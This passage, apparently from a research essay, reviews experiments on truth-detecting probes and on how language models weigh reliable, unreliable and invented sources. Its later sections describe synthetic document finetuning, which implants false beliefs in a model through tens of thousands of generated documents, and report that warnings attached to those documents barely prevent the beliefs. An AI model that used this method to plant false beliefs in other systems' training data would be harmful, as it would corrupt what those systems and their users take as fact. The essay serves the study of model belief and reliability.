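- To separate truth from obedience, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "[11]", which is wrong but follows the format, with "(13)", which is right but breaks it.

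On Llama, several earlier probes reached an AUROC of 0.99 or more in Nora's case, so they weren't just tracking a character's stated belief. The earlier probes did far worse with the brackets, where all but one ranked wrong answers that followed instructions above correct ones. The exception had reversed rankings on several other tests. Probes that seemed to track the speaker may therefore often have been tracking instructions.

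The researchers trained a new probe to avoid this. They started with simple true and false statements, then added questions whose prompts demanded the wrong answer. For example, the prompt might tell the model to answer "No" to everything and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. They labeled "Yes" as true, although the model gave "No" a probability of more than 99%. A probe that tracked obedience or likelihood would get these examples wrong.

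| Training examples for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt | Only the wrong answer obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, plus prompts that demand the wrong answer | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts with instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
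| A follow-up question about lying | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |

The new probe's score of 0.976 shows that the activations still separate correct answers from the persona's answers while the model is playing the persona. Some other probes did poorly because of what they had learned to detect, not because the network had lost the distinction.

The result replicated fairly well on two other models, with scores of 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.988 on Gemma 4, although an earlier probe did slightly better on Gemma 3. Fictional personas were the hardest, and on Gemma 3 the new probe scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the world of Harry Potter. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model may mix facts about fictional worlds with facts about the real one, because so much text describes those worlds consistently. Other influences on the probes remain unknown. On Gemma 4, the probe based on the question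 about lying passed all three special tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers shared a persona prompt.

### The assistant is a speaker too

Von Klinski and colleagues define truth as the assistant's default belief. They sampled five answers to each question from the ordinary assistant and kept the question only if the answers consistently matched the facts. This is a sensible choice for lie detection, which tests whether a model's output contradicts its default answer. But it makes every "true" answer also the one the assistant would give. A probe could therefore score perfectly by representing the assistant as a second speaker and comparing each answer with the assistant's.

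A bare text predictor makes the problem worse, because it has no default speaker. Its continuations of an encyclopedia article, a forum post and a sermon would express different beliefs. To choose a default, we would have to assume which writers to trust. Most of the recent experiments avoid this choice by using models trained for chat.

One exception is *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, in which Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether the boundary between true and other statements in sixteen models, some with chat training and some without, would stay stable when the definition of "true" changed. They trained a probe on ordinary labels, then relabeled a group of statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its classifications changed. Relabeling claims from fiction, such as one placing Gotham City in New Jersey, changed at most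 8.2% of classifications. Relabeling claims about invented things, such as one placing the city of "Norminsk" in "Jamoates", changed up to 40%.

The models apparently distinguished well-known fiction from fact more reliably than they distinguished unknown claims from true ones. This counts against the idea that the truth signal just measures how familiar a claim is, since Gotham City is familiar. But the names in the fictional claims had unusual letter patterns, while the invented names resembled real ones, so spelling may have helped. The large effect of unknown names also suggests that the signal may be less reliable for local news, because a report about an obscure bridge is more like a claim about Norminsk than one about Paris.

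### Truths that take several steps

The truth signal would have to work for conclusions as well as remembered facts to reflect a closure that a network could only infer from invoices and timetables. Poulis and colleagues tested this by making statements harder to check. Some involved counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

Probes trained on simple facts about cities failed on such statements. A probe trained on lists of two cities did hardly better than chance on lists of five, with an AUROC of 0.57. The activations did contain useful information, since a probe trained directly on lists of five reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on arithmetic with one operation did much worse with two operations and worse still with three.

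However, one result suggests that the network does have a general representation of correctness, at least for easy statements. A probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored an average of 0.96 on simple statements about cities at a late layer. Sums and city locations share little vocabulary, so the probe can't have relied on particular names or phrases. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones might carry the same representation through more steps.

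The direction also changed with the task. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the direction for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Different instructions to judge correctness produced similar directions, so the change wasn't just random variation. A network may represent a claim differently when it is only continuing a text than when it has to judge the claim, and only continuing a text resembles pretraining.

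If the signal is unreliable after a few steps of reasoning, it will be least reliable when the facts have to be inferred, which is when we most need it. Recognizing a claim in a newspaper headline takes little work, but inferring a closure from an invoice, a timetable and a driver's complaint takes several steps. A probe could therefore label the headline's claim true even if another part of the network had combined the evidence against it.

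### Beliefs that meet the usual criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, approach the evidence from philosophy. They use four criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for deciding whether an internal state counts as something like a belief:

- It should be accurate, which means that it distinguishes true statements from false ones.
- The model should use it, so that changing the state changes what the model does.
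- It should be coherent, so that related statements get compatible scores.
- It should be uniform, so that the same direction works in different domains.

Mendozza and Søgaard found that large models were strongly sensitive to truth and that pushing activations along a probe's direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that were consistent across domains. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts.

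This is a useful reply to the claim that text predictors represent only word patterns, but it doesn't establish whether those beliefs track events or reports of them. A network that accurately represented the contents of an excellent encyclopedia, including its mistakes, could meet all four criteria. The mistakes would be coherent, the network would use them, and they would barely reduce its accuracy on a test whose labels came from similar encyclopedias.

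### A speaker's belief, consensus and truth

The experiments with personas separate truth from what a particular speaker believes. They don't separate it from what most people or most experts believe, as a few false claims illustrate:

| False claim | Speaker | Popular opinion | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conspiracy theorist says that the Moon landing was staged | Accepts it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
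| A guest at a quiz says that a day on Mercury is shorter than a year there | Accepts it | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| An engineer says that a bridge is safe, though it has a crack nobody can detect | Accepts it | Accepts it | Accepts it |

A probe that labels the claim about the Moon landing false might be following the facts, expert opinion or popular opinion. The claim about Mercury rules out popular opinion, but not expert opinion. We would need claims like the one about the bridge to find out whether a signal goes beyond expert consensus.

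Existing test sets leave out such claims almost by design. Sturgeon and colleagues asked for claims that are false by "modern scientific/historical consensus". Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the assistant got wrong. These choices are reasonable, because researchers need labels they can trust and facts the model knows. But when every label agrees with the consensus, a probe for truth and a probe for consensus would get the same score.

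Darwin's ether is a slightly better test, because the consensus of 1882 differs from today's, and we saw that the truth signal matched today's. But a modern corpus contains far more recent science than Victorian science, and the recent texts often say outright that the older theories were wrong. A network could therefore give the ether a low score just by following later or more authoritative documents. It would be better to test a model trained only on text from before 1882. If its truth signal still gave the ether a low score, that would suggest the signal reflected evidence against the theory that the writers had missed, but it would more likely match the Victorian consensus.

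Common misconceptions are a more practical test, since many people repeat them and specialists contradict them. The truth signal is harder to read in statements about them. Vicidomini tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on several sets of paired statements, using a single direction found without labels and a full linear probe trained on labels. On familiar facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a set that mixed general facts with items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the scores were 0.638 and 0.841.

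So even a small model had information that helped separate truths from misconceptions, but most of it lay outside the single main direction. Vicidomini attributes the difference mainly to the variety of the material, because one direction has to fit many kinds of claim. Because the material was mixed, we can't tell how well either method did on the misconceptions alone. The full probe had also learned from labeled examples of the same kind, so it may have picked up how popular myths tend to sound. A probe trained only on plain facts and tested only on misconceptions would give clearer evidence.

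As with the OLMo3 experiments, even a signal that correctly marked every misconception as false would show only that a network can match careful sources where they contradict popular ones.

A further test would need labels from outside the text. Suppose a traffic sensor shows that a bridge was closed on a day when every newspaper reported it open, and the invoices and timetables in the corpus are consistent with a closure. We could train a probe on unrelated, well-established facts and apply it to the claim that the bridge was open. If the probe classified the claim as false in many such cases, the signal would be following indirect evidence about the event rather than the explicit consensus.

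## How models treat reliable, unreliable and invented sources

If a network represents bridge closures separately from reports of them, it should learn less from a newspaper that is often wrong than from one that is usually right. Researchers can test this without looking inside the network by inventing sources, deciding how reliable each one is, and measuring how much the network learns from each.

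### Learning from a source's track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) gave famous people aliases made of random letters. They finetuned a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag for the source and "xyz" is the alias. One tag marked a reliable source and another an unreliable one. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn the difference only from the training text.

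In the first stage of training, the text also contained questions and answers about the aliases, in separate documents. The answers agreed with every definition from the reliable source and contradicted every definition from the unreliable one. For example, if the reliable source defined xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". If the unreliable source defined abc as Socrates, an answer might state that abc had lived in the United Kingdom. In the second stage, the text contained only definitions of new aliases, some from each source. The researchers then asked the model about these aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fit the person in the definition.

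The model did better on aliases that the reliable source had defined. Krasheninnikov and colleagues report a small but significant difference over 20 runs, each with new aliases and tags. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the preference, because there were no questions and the model predicted both kinds of definition equally well. It had apparently learned in the first stage to absorb more from the reliable source.

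The gap was larger when the researchers asked for the name of the person behind an alias. But on that question, definitions with a third tag, new to the model, did even better than those from the reliable source. The researchers can't explain this result, which didn't occur when they trained on the text of both stages together.

Another experiment used sources that were only mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. When the reliable source was right 95% of the time and the unreliable source was wrong 95% of the time, the model relied more on a source's overall reliability than on the evidence about a particular alias. It learned wrong definitions from the reliable source more strongly than correct ones from the unreliable source, even though the training text contained answers that could have shown whether each definition was correct.

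The model doesn't seem to have remembered who told it what. While it answered a question, linear probes could not recover from its activations which source had defined the alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead found a difference in the training updates. An update on a definition from the reliable source pointed in a direction closer to the update that would help the model answer questions about that alias. So the model may simply learn claims from a bad source more weakly. A network could therefore discount bad reporters without keeping any separate record of the event and the report. (The probes did work when the alias came before the tag, so this may depend on the wording.)

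In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) controlled the reliability of two invented news sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews". They finetuned GPT-3 on the sources' conflicting descriptions of what 60 invented chatbots did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, each of which matched one of the two. If 75% of these descriptions matched TechNews, then TechNews was 75% reliable and BusinessNews was 25% reliable.

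The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. It gave TechNews's description 98% of the time when TechNews was always right, 100% when it was right 90% of the time, 92% when it was right 75% of the time, and 60% when the two sources were equally reliable. The model clearly learned which source to favor, but these figures don't show how much probability it assigned to TechNews's description. In the 75% case, a perfect predictor would assign that description a probability of 75%, but would give it every time if it always chose the more probable answer. The test also only required the model to recall a description, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

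In both experiments, as with the invented newspapers in *Formality is Favored*, models gave a source more weight because it agreed with other documents, whether or not those documents were accurate.

### Adding domain names to the training text

Web addresses might help a model learn which sources deserve attention. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested a simple version of this idea. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated that the models stored about one bit of biographical information per parameter when each biography appeared 100 times in varied wording.

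Allen-Zhu and Li then made seven-eighths of the training text "junk", consisting of biographies of people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared more than once. The models still saw each useful biography 100 times, but their capacity for useful facts could fall by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when every useful biography started with a special token, much as one might put "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. With the token and 300 repetitions of each useful biography, the models stored as much as they had from 100 repetitions without any junk.

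The models learned which documents were worth learning from without being told what the token meant. But the biographies counted as useful because their facts were repeated. They were no more accurate than the junk, since the same random procedure generated the facts in both. Junk that repeated the same facts about only 1,000 people did no harm even without the token. A domain name could therefore help a model learn from a website that keeps repeating the same false story about a bridge, just as it could with an encyclopedia.

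### Encyclopedias and fan fiction

Web searches also bring doubtful sources into assistants' prompts. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had a language model write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the *New York Times* to fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. Each document came with a web address. In one example, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a fan fiction character remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

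The prompts told the models to judge the quality of the sources and ignore untrustworthy ones. There were three tasks:

- The model got one untrustworthy document, among irrelevant web pages, and a question that the document answered. It was supposed to say that it didn't know.
- It got a good and a bad document that disagreed about a number, and was supposed to give the number from the good one.
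- It wrote a factual summary using a good and a bad document, and was supposed to leave out anything that came only from the bad one.

The first task was the hardest. Every model made errors more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy claim in nearly every case. The models were much better at choosing between two conflicting documents. When Ahdritz and Kleiman asked directly, all the models could also identify the better sources. The models therefore had information about source quality but often did not use it. Models that reason in writing before they answer did better on all three tasks, apparently because they could base the answer on a judgment they had already written down. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones in the same family.

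Training to predict text may reward copying from the only relevant document. When a passage and a question appear together in ordinary text, as in a reading test, the answer usually comes from the passage, whether or not the passage is true. A model that answers $9.5 billion has correctly predicted what such a test would count as right. The answer is still a mistake for an assistant told to ignore fiction, but the first task is weak evidence about whether a model can separate a claim from the facts. The second task is better evidence, and the models did fairly well on it. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may do better on both tasks.

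### A hint from a source that is always wrong

A prompt can also state exactly how reliable a source is, which lets researchers calculate how much a model should trust it. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small reasoning models four-option multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". In other versions, the hint came from a friend or a dog. The suggested answer was sometimes wrong.

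The researchers ran each question hundreds of times with and without the hint and measured the change in the log-odds of the suggested answer (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers). The models' answers depended on the source of the hint, but even a hint from a dog had a large effect. In Qwen 3.5 2B, a professor's hint raised the log-odds by an average of 3.86, and a dog's hint raised them by 2.40, which multiplies the odds by about 11. A friend's hint had nearly the same effect as a dog's.

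Guo and colleagues then described the source as a predictor that is correct with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If the suggested answer is right, the predictor suggests it with probability $r$. If some other answer is right, it suggests this one with probability $(1-r)/3$. By Bayes's rule, the hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

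$$\Delta=\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25%, which is chance, the hint carries no information, so the change should be zero. Below 25%, the hint is evidence against the suggested answer, and at 0% it rules that answer out.

| Stated accuracy of the source | Correct change in log-odds | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
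| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Qwen and Gemma both moved towards the suggested answer even when the prompt described the source as always wrong. When the source was no more accurate than chance, Qwen chose the suggested answer 85% of the time, compared with 49% without a hint. Gemma barely distinguished a source right 5% of the time from one right 95% of the time.

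The models could respond to simpler signs that an answer was wrong. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of X still rose, but only by about 0.44 in both models.

This is a clear failure to discount a bad source, because the prompt contained everything needed for the calculation. Its relevance to text prediction is less clear, because these models had training beyond prediction. Guo and colleagues show with a small artificial model that rewarding a model for following hints can make it follow uninformative ones too, though they offer this only as a possible cause. The models that failed were also small, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at calculations involving reliability.

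### Changing the record

Another way to test what a model follows is to change the record and leave the events alone. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers choose a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and train another model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to study how deeply a model comes to hold a false claim. For each claim they generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They mostly used Llama 3.3 70B and tested 24 false claims of four grades of plausibility:

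| Grade | Example of a false claim | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge, on inspection |
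| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

Slocum and colleagues tested generality, meaning whether a model uses a claim in tasks that don't mention it. In one case, they trained a model to believe that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Claims from the training documents affected the model's answers on tasks like these, but egregious claims had less effect. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for distant consequences.

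To test robustness, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that made the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most claims survived, but some of the egregious ones did not. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognized it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

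A convincing prompt, without any training, also made the model use a false claim in related tasks, but the model often abandoned the claim when pressed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to make prompted claims hold up as well as those implanted by training. It finetuned a model on documents about many false facts, with each document stating its fact at the start. The model then treated new facts in its prompt almost like implanted ones on some tests, but fell short on others.

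Slocum and colleagues tested internal representation with two kinds of probe. They trained the first on ordinary true and false statements. It mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false, except for the most egregious claims. It did much the same when the false claim came only from a prompt, even though the model quickly abandoned such claims, so this probe is a poor measure of how firmly a model holds a claim.

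For a second, stricter probe, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model and added 20 topics they hadn't implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. It recognized most implanted falsehoods as false, but by this test the most plausible ones looked the same as genuine knowledge. The probe failed on all the false events from after the original training data ended, and on three of the five from before.

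### Why plausibility matters

The probability the model gave a false claim before finetuning predicted fairly well how firmly the claim took hold, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most of the tests. A likely reason is that claims differ in how much of the record they conflict with. Few documents depend on whether a particular golfer turned down an offer, but the law of gravity affects what people write about orbits, tides, satellites and the length of the year. Training on 40,000 new documents leaves most of what the model learned from that writing intact. The model can then use the new law when a question resembles the invented documents and the old law otherwise.

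The probe's success on the less plausible claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe responded partly to whether a text seemed normal, and words expressing surprise appeared more often in their invented documents than in ordinary web pages. The probe may therefore have detected the style of the documents as well as the falsehood of the claims.

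If someone forged every document about a bridge in an archive, a historian with no other evidence would get its history wrong, but this wouldn't show that the historian couldn't tell a bridge from a document. A model that follows a forged record may therefore still represent events separately from reports. Resisting a false claim about gravity doesn't settle whether a model does this, since both the facts and most of the record contradict the claim. We learn more by testing models on documents that contain reasons to doubt them.

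### Documents with a warning at the top

Slocum and colleagues varied the apparent credibility of their documents. In one version, well-known people and institutions made the false claim. In another, the people and institutions were invented but believable, and in a third the documents named nobody. These changes did not affect how well models adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language made adoption somewhat weaker on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

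The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified which parts were false. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. A prefix describing each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better. When the researchers asked the model whether it should trust these documents, it easily identified the warning and classified them as false. Even without a warning, the original model rated most of the invented documents as highly synthetic, but it still learned from them.

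A human reader who saw such a warning 40,000 times would not believe the claim. The model could evidently identify a document as unreliable when using it to answer a question, but this ability had little effect on what the model learned from such documents in training.

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also reports that finetuning a model on documents that flag a claim as false makes it believe the claim. According to a news report on the work, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the denial many times or were presented as coming from a debunked conspiracy website. When the documents added a specific correction, such as that Noah Lyles, not the singer Ed Sheeran, had won the gold medal in the 100 metres, the average rate of belief fell to 39.9%. Unlike a bare denial, such a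 correction gives the model a rival claim to learn.

The training objective helps explain why warnings have so little effect. If a document begins with a warning and then describes cakes baking at 450°F, a network could predict the description by storing either 450°F as the usual temperature for cakes or the fact that documents with this warning mention 450°F. Both fit the document equally well, and only other text about baking, without the warning, would favour the second. In the experiment with aliases, the questions and answers in the first stage provided this kind of evidence, and the model learned to discount the bad source. The 40,000 web pages in Slocum and colleagues' training text probably contained little about the temperature of cakes. A full pretraining corpus contains far more documents that could contradict a false claim, so a warning might have more effect there.

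Some signs of unreliability do seem to reduce how much models believe the claims they are finetuned on. In an informal follow-up to *Negation Neglect*, a forum user called gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a flat statement that the document below was false. But belief fell significantly when the text named a known fiction author as the source, or when a credible expert called the claim false. The user had expected this because ordinary text contains many novels with named authors and many experts who debunk claims, but few documents that begin by announcing that they are false. The experiment was small, and its result fits poorly with the one about the conspiracy website, which should also have been a familiar kind of source.

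Slocum and colleagues prevented the model from absorbing any of the false claims by training it on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that listed the false facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the instruction was removed, the model no longer gave the false answers. In documents, the same instruction prevented belief only in the egregious claims and weakened it in the others. One reason may be that the instruction already contained the facts, so the model could predict the conversations without storing them. But the longer warning also summarized the false facts, and models trained with it still came to believe the more plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that when a model is told to pretend, training changes how it plays a role and not how it ordinarily answers. This would fit Sturgeon and colleagues'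 finding that training a model to speak as Darwin hardly moved its truth signal towards Darwin's beliefs.
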